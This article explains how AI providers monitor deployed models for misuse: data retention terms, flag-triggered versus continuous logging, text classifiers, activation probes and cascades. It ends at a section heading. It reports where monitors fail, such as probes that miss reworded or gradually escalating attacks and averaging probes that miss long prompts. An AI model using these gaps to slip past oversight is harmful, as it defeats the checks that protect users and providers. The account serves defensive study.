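# Trigger-based and continuous monitoring of deployed AI models for misuse

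## How misuse monitoring works and where the designs differ

Companies that run AI models use misuse monitoring to find customers who break their rules. Automated systems check what people type into a model and what the model writes back, staff look into some of the suspicious cases, and the company may warn a user, restrict an account or close it. These companies are developers of large language models, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models) and Google, and cloud providers that sell access to such models, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google.

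These companies differ over how much text they need to keep. *Continuous logging* means storing all prompts and outputs for a set period, whether or not anything looked wrong. *Trigger-based monitoring* means storing, reviewing or escalating content only after an automated signal marks it as suspicious. In 2026 this difference became a selling point. Many businesses had arranged *zero data retention* (ZDR), under which the provider, with narrow exceptions, does not keep their prompts and outputs after processing. In June, Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models, even for businesses with ZDR, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system meant to let customers avoid such a requirement.

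### What counts as misuse

Each provider publishes a usage policy, and misuse is whatever that policy forbids. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits breaking into computer systems without the owner's permission, writing ransomware, designing weapons, running phishing schemes and tracking people without their consent, among many other things. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit similar activities, as well as academic dishonesty, real-money gambling and political campaigning. A monitor may therefore have to look for things as different as a nerve agent and a ghost-written essay, so no single figure can describe how well it performs.

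Some of the rules cover conduct that a monitor cannot detect from a single conversation. For example, Anthropic forbids coordinating malicious activity across several accounts and returning under a new account after a ban.

Other rules depend on whether the user has permission. Anthropic allows security testing on systems that the user owns or has authority to test, so the same request to look for weaknesses in a web server may be paid security work or the start of a break-in. OpenAI also grants some partners exceptions for uses it otherwise forbids. Anthropic warns that running into one of its automatic blocks "does not by itself indicate a violation".

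### Why refusals are not enough

Monitoring is useful even when developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, because that training sometimes fails and a determined user can try many times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, includes a test in which an automated attacker gets *n* attempts and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one. Small failure rates add up quickly under that rule. For example, a hypothetical model that responded safely in 99.9% of attempts would pass a test of 1,000 attempts with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, if the attempts were independent. OpenAI therefore treats refusal training as one layer of protection and adds other safeguards, such as classifiers, in production.

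The same system card also describes evaluations on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, though the wider conversation may. OpenAI reran these prompts with a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations, so in this case monitoring informs the model's refusals.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group whose methods Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI at every stage. Cases like this are good evidence that refusals fail to stop some serious misuse, but they don't show how much the monitors miss, since Anthropic could only report what it had found. For the same reason,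 its statement that it found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, doesn't establish that none occurred.

A refusal also leaves the user free to try again, and only action against the account changes that. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but the company also enforces its terms of service and regional restrictions, so the number is a poor guide to the amount of dangerous use.

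### From request to enforcement

When a request reaches the provider's servers, automated checks score it, often while the model is still answering. The main tool is the *classifier*, a model that scores text for signs of a given kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company's classifiers are prompted or specially trained Claude models, and that several can run at once, each checking for a different type of harm. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also names blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.

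When a check detects a possible rule violation, the system raises a *flag*, an automated mark on the request, conversation or account. Anthropic's system can also respond immediately by adding instructions that steer the model away from, for example, writing malware. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the reply altogether. Checks that run after the user has received an answer can only help the provider prevent further misuse.

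Four measures describe how well the flags work:

- The *base rate* is the share of all traffic that is misuse before any check is made.
- The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of real misuse that a monitor flags.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate use that a monitor flags by mistake.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that turn out to be real misuse, and it can be low even with an accurate classifier if misuse is rare.

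After scoring, the provider either stores the text or discards it. A flag may then lead to *human review*, in which a person reads stored content to confirm or dismiss the flag. Often a second automated system reviews the content first. For the models it sells directly on its Azure cloud, Microsoft checks for signs of recurring abuse and may then sample the customer's prompts and outputs. AI models review the sample by default, and people read it where necessary. Google's *Abuse monitoring* likewise combines automatic scanning of requests to its Gemini models with manual checks on projects that show repeated suspicious activity.

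Providers can also learn of possible misuse from outside their monitoring pipeline. OpenAI takes reports from users, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources among the ways the company learns of misuse. These tips are much less useful if the provider has already deleted the conversations they concern.

The last step is enforcement, in which Anthropic may warn a user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. OpenAI considers how severe the violation is and whether there were earlier ones, and it hears appeals. A cloud provider's customer is often a business whose own users typed the offending prompts, so Google and AWS may ask the customer for an explanation and may cut off access if the customer doesn't reply or the answer is unsatisfactory. Providers then use what investigators learn to update their classifiers and policies.

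### Four separate choices

Choosing between trigger-based and continuous monitoring involves several decisions: what to scan, what to store, what to analyse together and who may read the data. Deciding one of these often does not settle the others.

Providers can scan traffic for misuse without storing it, so a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement can still include monitoring. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models that the company considers capable enough to require 30-day retention by default, and describes a temporary arrangement that lets eligible businesses use some of them with ZDR. Under that arrangement, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. Microsoft stores nothing for human reviewers when a customer is approved for what it calls modified abuse monitoring, but its automated systems may still examine prompts and outputs as they pass.

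Providers that store all traffic can still limit what their staff read. Google may log every prompt and response for a version of its Gemini 4 model with looser limits on cybersecurity work. Its staff may read prompts that classifiers flag if the customer uses Google's cloud under the standard online terms, but by default they may not read any if the customer has a negotiated master agreement. Anthropic keeps all the traffic of its Covered Models but by default gives no employee access to it; an approved reviewer can open a conversation only by a controlled route, for instance after a flag. A system that scans and stores everything but lets people read only what is flagged combines continuous storage with trigger-based human review, so neither label describes the whole system.

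*Cross-request monitoring*, the analysis of several requests, sessions or accounts together, is a separate design choice. OpenAI's existing ZDR-compatible safeguards assess each interaction separately, and the company says it is building something new because some serious risks show only across several interactions. Requests can be linked without storing their text. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which covers Amazon's service for running models from many developers, described a system that stored no prompts or outputs and looked for recurring behaviour only in the classifiers' results. Such a system can find an account that is flagged repeatedly, but it is much less likely to connect twenty requests that each looked harmless, because the classifiers would not have flagged them.

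The four choices can be made separately, but they are not wholly independent. Once a provider deletes a text, its staff can no longer read it, compare it with later traffic or run a better classifier over it.

### Five designs

Most of the systems now in use come close to one of five designs, or combine several.

In the first design, *store all and read on a flag*, the provider temporarily stores every conversation, scans them all with automated systems, and lets staff read a conversation only if it has been flagged. Anthropic's rule for Covered Models is the clearest example.

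*Store only on a flag* means that the provider keeps the text of a conversation only if a classifier flags it. According to the current edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon uses this design for most OpenAI models but retains all traffic for Claude Fable, the strongest Claude model on general sale. OpenAI reserves the right to impose the same design, which it calls Safety Retention, on particular zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

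*Scan and discard* systems always discard the text and keep, at most, the classifiers' results. The earlier AWS system worked this way, and no human had access to prompts or outputs.

A provider can also use *aggregate analysis*, which means studying groups of similar conversations through summaries, without reading individual ones. One of Anthropic's tools sorts conversations into broad topic clusters so that analysts can see what people use Claude for. A related technique, hierarchical summarisation, summarises single interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse at the account level. This technique is only loosely "aggregate", because it produces suspicions about particular customers. Providers generally run aggregate analysis on top of another design, which supplies the material to summarise.

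The newest idea is to *leave the logs with the customer*. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) automatically monitors activity across requests without giving staff access to customer content. ZDR customers store the conversations on infrastructure they control, and OpenAI's automated systems analyse the text there and send back a limited signal about the type of activity. Anthropic is introducing a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which combines automated monitoring with the option of customer-controlled storage.

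### Two conversations, one day later

Suppose a user asks a model to probe a company's login page for weaknesses, and a classifier flags the request. The user may be a criminal or a tester hired by the company. Another user asks for a polite message telling customers that a parcel is waiting, and no classifier flags that request. The message may be for a courier firm, or it may be part of a phishing scheme run from many accounts. The table shows only the copies that each design, in its pure form, has kept for monitoring after a day. A provider may hold others for product features such as chat history.

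| Design | Login-page request (flagged) | Parcel message (unflagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Store all and read on a flag | Full text with the provider. Automated systems can analyse it and approved reviewers can open it. | Full text with the provider. Automated systems can analyse it, but by default no staff can read it. |
| Store only on a flag | Full text with the provider. Automated systems can analyse it and, under some terms, staff can read it. | No text, so nobody at the provider can read it. |
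| Scan and discard | A classifier result but no text. Nobody at the provider can read the conversation. | At most a classifier result. Nobody at the provider can read the conversation. |
| Analyse aggregates | A contribution to a summary or a topic count. Analysts can read the summary only. | The same as for the flagged request. |
| Leave the logs with the customer | Full text in the customer's storage. The customer can read it; the provider's staff see the category and severity of the alert. | Full text in the customer's storage. The customer can read it; the provider's staff see nothing. |

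Zero data retention policies usually make an exception for child abuse images. OpenAI, for example, keeps an image for manual review if its scanner detects possible abuse material.

The differences in the right-hand column affect what a provider can investigate later. If forty similar parcel messages turn up the following week from accounts that share a payment card, a provider that stored everything can go back to the first one and see what else that user asked for. Automated systems working on customer-held logs can do the same within the logs they reach. With flag-only storage or scan and discard, the early messages are gone. Aggregate analysis might show a growing cluster of parcel notices but not who wrote them. Logs of unflagged text also intrude on privacy, because most of the people whose messages they contain have done nothing wrong.

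Deleting unflagged text also limits what a provider can learn about its monitor. The provider can estimate precision by reviewing flagged conversations, but it cannot measure the detection rate on live traffic because the cases its classifiers missed have been deleted. It has to rely on test sets, which may not resemble what real offenders write. Keeping a random sample of unflagged traffic would partly solve this, although where misuse is rare, the sample has to be very large to contain any. OpenAI allows itself to do something similar for one of its services, retaining flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review.

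## What providers store, for how long, and who may read it

How much text a provider can search for misuse depends on the product, the model and the customer's contract. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely store conversations from personal accounts. Businesses can often get an exemption, although this has become harder for the strongest models since June 2026. None of the five providers says that its staff routinely read unflagged conversations to look for misuse, but some terms would allow it.

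### Personal accounts

According to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, then removes them from its systems within 30 days. It makes exceptions for chats it has already separated from the user's account and for security or legal obligations. Temporary chats stay out of the user's chat history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

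Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the same 30-day limit for chats that users delete from the personal versions of Claude. If a user lets Anthropic train on their chats, the company may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic applies the same two periods to flagged chats in its business products.

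An automated flag is enough to start these longer periods, without human confirmation. If a crime writer's chat about poisons sets off a classifier by mistake, Anthropic may keep the chat for two years and the scores for another five. Once the chat is deleted, its reviewers can no longer check whether the flag was right. OpenAI's retention terms for ChatGPT contain no separate period for flagged chats, only the general exception for security and legal reasons.

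OpenAI lets a limited number of employees and contractors read consumer content to investigate abuse or security incidents, help users who ask for support, handle legal matters and improve its models. Users can opt out of the last use, and OpenAI logs all access. Of the five designs, both companies' consumer services come closest to *store all and read on a flag*, although OpenAI's reading for support or model improvement doesn't depend on a flag.

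### The terms side by side

Microsoft, Google and AWS set their own terms for the models on their cloud platforms, including models that OpenAI and Anthropic developed. The table lists the default for each arrangement and the main ways to avoid storage or human reading.

| Provider and product | Stored by default, and for how long | What can lead staff to read it | Exemptions | Closest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
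| **Consumer** | | | | |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Abuse or security investigation, support, legal matters, model improvement | Opt-out from model improvement only | Store all and read on a flag |
| Anthropic: Claude Free, Pro and Max | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; flagged chats up to 2 years | Not stated in the retention terms | Opt-out from model training only | Store all and read on a flag |
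| **Business** | | | | |
| OpenAI: API | Prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | Abuse investigation, engineering support, legal compliance | Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, with approval | Store all and read on a flag; scan and discard for exempt customers |
| Anthropic: Covered Models | All prompts and outputs, 30 days; flagged content longer | Controlled access, for example after a flag | Temporary ZDR for eligible customers | Store all and read on a flag |
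| Microsoft: models it sells directly on Azure | Prompts and outputs for human review; no period given | A flag or a suspected pattern of abuse | Modified abuse monitoring, with approval | Probably store only on a flag |
| Google: most of its own models | Prompts, after a classifier detects suspicious activity, up to 90 days | A flag | Customers with a negotiated master agreement | Store only on a flag |
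| Google: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Potentially all prompts and responses, up to 30 days | A flag, under the standard online terms | Master agreement, from human review only | Store all, inside the customer's cloud environment |
| Google: Claude Fable and Mythos, newer GPT models | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days | A flag | ZDR, if the model's developer approves | Store all and read on a flag |
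| Amazon Bedrock: Claude models before Fable 5 | Nothing | No reading | None needed | Scan and discard |
| AWS: most OpenAI models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Automated analysis only | ZDR for eligible customers | Store only on a flag |
| AWS: Claude Fable on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | A flag, though AWS's wording varies | ZDR until 31 December 2026 for eligible customers | Store all and read on a flag |

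### OpenAI's API, from full logs to none

Software companies usually reach OpenAI's models through its API, an interface that lets one program send prompts to another. By default, OpenAI writes *abuse monitoring logs*, which may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier results. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or anyone else from harm. Some features separately store *application state*, the text they need to work, such as the history of a conversation the customer wants to resume.

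Approved customers can choose between two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their prompts and outputs out of the abuse logs but still lets them use features that store application state. Zero data retention (ZDR) also keeps prompts and outputs out of those logs, and it turns off optional storage. For example, OpenAI's main interface for generating responses normally stores them for at least 30 days, but not under ZDR. Some features, including file storage and batch processing, aren't eligible for ZDR and may keep text even when it is on.

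OpenAI's zero data retention also has small exceptions. OpenAI may hold encrypted intermediate calculations on its processors for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts, and it keeps the response to a background request on disk for about ten minutes.

Both exemptions remove customer content from the abuse logs, but OpenAI doesn't promise to discard the classifier results. ConductAtlas, an archive of company terms, quotes OpenAI as saying that it may run any business data through classifiers and that the resulting classifications contain none of the data. A ZDR customer's traffic therefore falls under *scan and discard*. OpenAI also makes these customers responsible for their own users' compliance with its policies.

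OpenAI can withdraw either exemption from a particular customer, for particular models, after written notice. Under *Safety Retention*, it may store and let staff read only content its classifiers flag as potentially breaking its usage policies or the customer's agreement. OpenAI may impose Safety Retention only to deal with severe risks, but once it is in place, OpenAI may also keep flagged content that poses no severe risk. For example, if OpenAI imposed it over a suspected cyberattack, staff could also read a flagged ghost-written essay, since academic dishonesty breaks its policies too. The alternative is *Private Retention*, which uses Private Safety Processing (PSP). OpenAI may then keep flagged content and a sample of requests in encrypted logs for automated review, but excludes them from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

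Suppose a customer sends 1,000 prompts a day and classifiers flag two of them. Under the default terms, OpenAI may hold about 30,000 of the customer's prompts at any time. Under ZDR it holds none, apart from the exceptions above. Safety Retention adds the two flagged prompts each day, which OpenAI keeps for a period it doesn't specify. Private Retention may add the two flagged prompts and a sample of the day's requests, but staff normally can't read any of them.

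Customers who want their data stored outside the United States must first get approval for one of these controls. A European company that asks for European storage will therefore usually move off the default logging arrangement, even if it doesn't object to monitoring.

OpenAI lets ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers decide how long it retains their data. According to ConductAtlas, it removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. How far back OpenAI can look for misuse in these workspaces may therefore depend on the customer.

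### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Covered Models took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies on every platform that offers them. By November, the rule covered three versions of Claude Fable and three of Claude Mythos. Each Fable version uses the same underlying model as the Mythos version with the same number, but has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Only approved partners can use Mythos.

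The rule applies to organisations that had ZDR, whether they buy Claude from Anthropic or through a cloud provider. These organisations can keep ZDR for older models. If they buy directly from Anthropic, they can turn on retention for a single workspace and leave the others unchanged. The rule changed nothing for consumers or for businesses on standard terms, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

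Anthropic says it stores text because some attacks become visible only across many requests. One user may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will succeed. An espionage or extortion campaign may consist of many tasks that reveal little on their own. These are good reasons to store text for some time, but Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose 30 days. By the end of a three-month campaign, Anthropic will have deleted the text from the first two months unless something in it was flagged.

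Only a small set of approved reviewers can open the stored conversations, and the system records every access in a log that they can't alter or suppress. Eligible organisations can get these access records and add encryption keys that they manage themselves. Anthropic has also said it won't train new models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety, according to a Free Press Journal article about Microsoft's decision to keep its staff off Fable 5.

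Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days, except when the law requires keeping it or when a second exception applies, which Anthropic describes in two ways. Its explanation of the rule exempts content that automated systems have flagged, while its list of Covered Models exempts content under safety investigation. The first wording could cover much more text, since most flags may never lead to an investigation. Anthropic's general business terms suggest that a flag alone is enough, since they set a two-year limit for flagged chats.

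Anthropic has since relaxed the rule for some of the customers it was written for. The temporary ZDR arrangement lets eligible businesses use Fable in their own internal applications, and is meant to last until they can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic hasn't said how many businesses qualify. Until the arrangement ends, their Fable traffic falls under *scan and discard*, so Anthropic has no stored record of that traffic to use in the cross-request analysis it gave as the reason for the rule.

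### Azure and Google Cloud

Under an August 2025 edition of its terms for Vertex AI, its platform for businesses that build on AI models, Google could log prompts only after a classifier had detected suspicious activity. Microsoft, by contrast, was then widely understood to store everything sent to the OpenAI models on Azure for a month. According to a February reply to a customer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), the company's public help forum, the service kept prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse.

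The current terms are harder to compare. Microsoft no longer states a retention period. Its automated review of sampled prompts and outputs stores nothing, but Microsoft does keep data for human review, in separate stores for different regions. Reviewers may open material there only if the system has flagged it or if it belongs to a potentially abusive pattern of use. This suggests that Microsoft stores prompts only when they are flagged, but it doesn't say outright that unflagged prompts never enter the store. If they do, Azure belongs under *store all and read on a flag* instead.

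Reviewers on Azure must request access from a team manager, work from secured computers and retrieve records by their request number. Reviewers for services that customers run in the European Economic Area are also located there. Customers with modified abuse monitoring can check an account setting to confirm that logging is off. Microsoft offers this exemption only to customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and warns that stricter criteria may apply to some advanced models. It has also acknowledged that its detection of abuse may be less accurate without human review.

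These rules don't cover Claude on Azure. There, as Microsoft explains, Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, so Anthropic's terms apply.

Google, by contrast, now stores more. For most of its own models, it still logs prompts only after a classifier detects something suspicious, but it keeps them for up to 90 days, three times as long as in 2025. Under an August 2026 edition of Google's terms, customers could still apply for an exemption through a form. The current edition mentions no such form for these models, although customers with a negotiated master agreement remain exempt by default.

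Google stores much more for models it designates "Advanced AI", logging every prompt and response for up to 30 days. In August the category contained only Claude models, and Google has since added the newer GPT families. A third arrangement covers Google's own Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Google may log all of its traffic and turn it into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments that make similar texts easier to match. Google places these logs inside the customer's cloud environment and describes them as meeting "zero data retention" standards for customers whose contracts rule out human review. The phrase can therefore mean 30 days of storage on Google's platform, whereas OpenAI uses it to mean deletion after processing.

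Google and Anthropic also give different accounts of how they handle Claude Fable data. Google requires customers to share their Fable 5 prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud. Both accounts would be true if Anthropic's automated tools examined the logs inside Google's systems, but neither company says so explicitly.

### Amazon Bedrock

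AWS has changed its terms the most. Until the spring of 2026, it stored no prompts or outputs from Bedrock for misuse monitoring. When Claude Fable 5 arrived in June, AWS required customers to let it keep their data and share it with Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that data from every earlier model had stayed within AWS. According to its *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the Fable data itself, carries out any human review and gives Anthropic no content.

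Customers consent to this through a setting that specifies the most they will allow: no storage, storage, or storage with human review by AWS. Each model has its own minimum, and Bedrock refuses requests from customers whose setting is too strict for the model. Claude Fable requires storage with human review. AWS still stores nothing for models that allow zero retention, such as Claude Opus 4.8, even if the customer has chosen the most permissive setting to use Fable. An administrator can also forbid storage across a whole organisation, but it then loses access to Fable.

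For OpenAI's models, the coverage of misuse monitoring depends partly on where the offender bought access. Under the cloud terms, AWS keeps only flagged traffic for most of these models, for automated analysis, while Google keeps all traffic for the newer ones. OpenAI also keeps all traffic by default for customers who buy directly. Investigators tracing an old campaign could therefore find a month of complete records with one seller and only scattered flagged requests with another, even if the offender used the same model throughout.

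### Whether staff read unflagged conversations

Google's terms tie human review for misuse to flagged prompts. Microsoft's are slightly broader, because a reviewer may open prompts that belong to a suspicious pattern even if each prompt looks harmless by itself. Anthropic gives a flag as an example of when a reviewer may gain access, so there may be other grounds. ConductAtlas quotes OpenAI as limiting employees' access to stored API data to engineering support, investigations of potential abuse and legal compliance. An investigation usually starts from some suspicion, but OpenAI doesn't say that it must come from a classifier.

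AWS comes closest to claiming a right to read unflagged text. Its abuse-detection terms provide for possible human review only of flagged Fable traffic, but its retention terms allow it to review Fable data "on any request". This may be loose drafting, and AWS nowhere describes routine reading, but a customer who relied on the abuse-detection terms would be assuming a limit that is missing from the retention terms.

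These are the providers' own descriptions of their practice, and most customers cannot check them, though some can do so in part. Google's Access Transparency service, which gives customers records of what Google staff do with their content, covers both its ordinary abuse logs and its logs for Advanced AI. Anthropic offers something similar to eligible organisations. Neither company provides such records to consumers under these terms.

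### What the terms leave open

No provider publishes the score at which a classifier raises a flag. Google refers to "suspicious activity that requires further investigation", and OpenAI to content that potentially violates its policies. Microsoft gives more detail, saying that its system considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional, for instance because a customer repeatedly tries to get around the safeguards. Some secrecy is justified, because offenders could use exact thresholds to stay below them. That reason doesn't apply to the share of traffic that each provider flags or the share that a person reads, but the terms contain neither figure. Without them, a customer can't tell whether "store only on a flag" means that the provider keeps one prompt in a million or one in fifty.

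Several of the time limits also have exceptions. OpenAI can extend its 30-day limit when reasonably necessary to prevent harm, and Anthropic can keep consumer chats for as long as necessary to combat violations of its policy. Neither sets a maximum for these cases. Microsoft doesn't say how large its samples are or how long it keeps what human reviewers see.

The providers say little about how they decide who gets an exemption. OpenAI requires approval and further conditions that it doesn't specify, Google exempts customers with negotiated contracts, and Anthropic contacts the organisations it considers eligible for temporary zero data retention. Large companies probably benefit most, since they have account managers and custom contracts. A small firm or individual handling equally sensitive material will usually have to accept the default.

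Anthropic's criteria for a Covered Model are similarly vague. They cover models that represent "a substantial step up from prior generations" and create elevated risk if misused, but Anthropic publishes no measurable threshold, such as a test score. Businesses that rely on ZDR therefore can't predict which future Anthropic models will require storage.

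## Checking each request with classifiers and probes

Providers that store only flagged text use an automated score to decide whether to keep a conversation, and those that store everything use much the same scores to decide which conversations a person may open. The score comes from a text classifier, which processes what the user and the model wrote, or from an *activation probe*, a small classifier that processes the deployed model's internal activations instead of its text. A conversation that scores below a threshold passes. A higher score may lead to a flag, a blocked reply or a check by a slower, more accurate model.

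### Scoring the text

A prompted text classifier is a general-purpose language model that receives the user's request and instructions on what to look for, then returns a verdict or a number. Anthropic trains its specialized classifiers on artificial examples based on written rules for one subject, such as chemical weapons.

Text classifiers of this kind are expensive. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first paper on the method, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations.

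That system checked prompts and replies separately, and Anthropic's researchers later found that it missed some exchanges in which neither looked harmful by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the prompt and updates its score as the reply grows. Testers found serious gaps about half as often per attempt, but the new classifier used 50% more compute.

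A provider could get better judgements by using a stronger model as the classifier, but this would cost more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that using a model as capable as the monitored one to check every interaction could double the cost of the service. Activation probes are meant to avoid most of that cost.

### Scoring the model's activations

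A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which help determine the next token and normally aren't used again. If text about breaking into a computer tends to produce different activations from text about other subjects, a small program can learn the difference.

The simplest such program is a *linear probe*. Engineers run many harmful and harmless texts through the model, collect the activations from one of its layers, and fit a set of weights that separates the two groups. For a new text of n tokens, the probe computes

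score = σ( b + (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) )

Here x₁ is the list of activations for the first token, x₂ is the list for the second, and so on. The list w has the same length and contains learned weights. The product w·x₁ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b is also learned, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The system acts if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

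Real models have thousands of activations per token in each layer, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic short. Let w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and take a text of three tokens with activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). The dot products of w with these activations are 2, −1 and 3, and their average is about 1.33. Adding b gives 0.33, and σ(0.33) is about 0.58. This score exceeds a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.9.

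Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate text classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In an earlier paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

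Averaging over the whole text works poorly on long inputs because a few harmful sentences barely change the average. In the Google tests, the averaging probe detected 86% of attacks in short prompts but under 1% in prompts close to the model's maximum length. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe that scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, which raised detection on the long prompts to 97%.

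Probes can also score a reply while the model is writing it. Anthropic's version computes a score at each token and smooths it over the preceding tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. Whether the provider can stop a harmful reply partway through depends on how it runs the probe. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that offers two options. An inline probe can end the request before the next token appears, while an asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and adds no delay. With an inline probe, the operator must decide whether to let text through unchecked or stop it when the probe takes too long. A slow server therefore either reduces coverage or interrupts service to legitimate users.

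### Sending doubtful cases to a slower model

Providers can combine a check that uses little compute with one that uses more in a *cascade*. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the first check is a probe with two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model, whose classification is final.

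Anthropic's cascade sends everything above the probe's threshold to a text classifier, however high the score, and averages the two results, giving the probe slightly more weight. Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and classifier's scores on known attacks were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, and that combining the probe and classifier caught more attacks than either did alone.

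The cost of a cascade is easy to estimate. If checking an exchange with the expensive classifier costs 1 unit, the cheap check costs c, and a share e of traffic goes on to the expensive classifier, the average cost per exchange is

cost = c + e

An earlier Anthropic cascade used a small text classifier for the first check, with c at about one third and e at about 10%. It used an average of 0.43 units of compute per request, and the first check accounted for 77% of that because it ran on every request. In the latest version, a probe does the first check, so c is close to zero, and e is about 5.5%. Average compute falls to about 0.055 units per request, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

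Elaborate later stages can use up these savings. OpenAI runs a longer cascade to detect misbehaviour by its own models rather than misuse by customers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists its stages as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That may be acceptable for a company's internal research, but it is a lot to add to every customer's request.

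A cascade cannot detect misuse that its first stage fails to flag. Engineers therefore set the first threshold low and accept many mistaken escalations, since the only immediate effect of each is some extra computation. For example, Anthropic set the first threshold of its earlier cascade so that the vast majority of attacks from its own tests reached the second stage.

### Google's probes for Gemini

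Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes mostly on short prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on several kinds of text that differed from the training data. They checked only users' prompts and left the model's replies for later work. The table compares the averaging linear probe, the probe they selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself used as a text classifier.

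| Test | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection rate** | | | |
| Attacks in short prompts | 86% | 91% | 91% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 1% | 97% | 94% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | 37% | 74% | 86% |
| Attacks altered by publicly known methods | 30% | 98% | 91% |
| Attacks reworded by an AI model | 52% | 58% | 79% |
| **False-positive rate** | | | |
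| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

In Google's tests, the selected probe matched the language model on short attacks at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and flagged about half as many legitimate security questions. It did much worse on reworded attacks and on conversations that gradually turned malicious. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers because an attacker has less control over a model's internal representations than over its output. Google's results support this for publicly known attack methods but not for reworded attacks, of which the probe missed twice as many as the language model.

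Combining the probe with a language model gave the best results. A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars on most of these comparisons overlap, so the ranking of the best systems is uncertain. The cost savings are stronger evidence for cascades because they are too large for this uncertainty to matter. Google has since used these findings to deploy misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

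### Reflection AI's probe for cyber misuse

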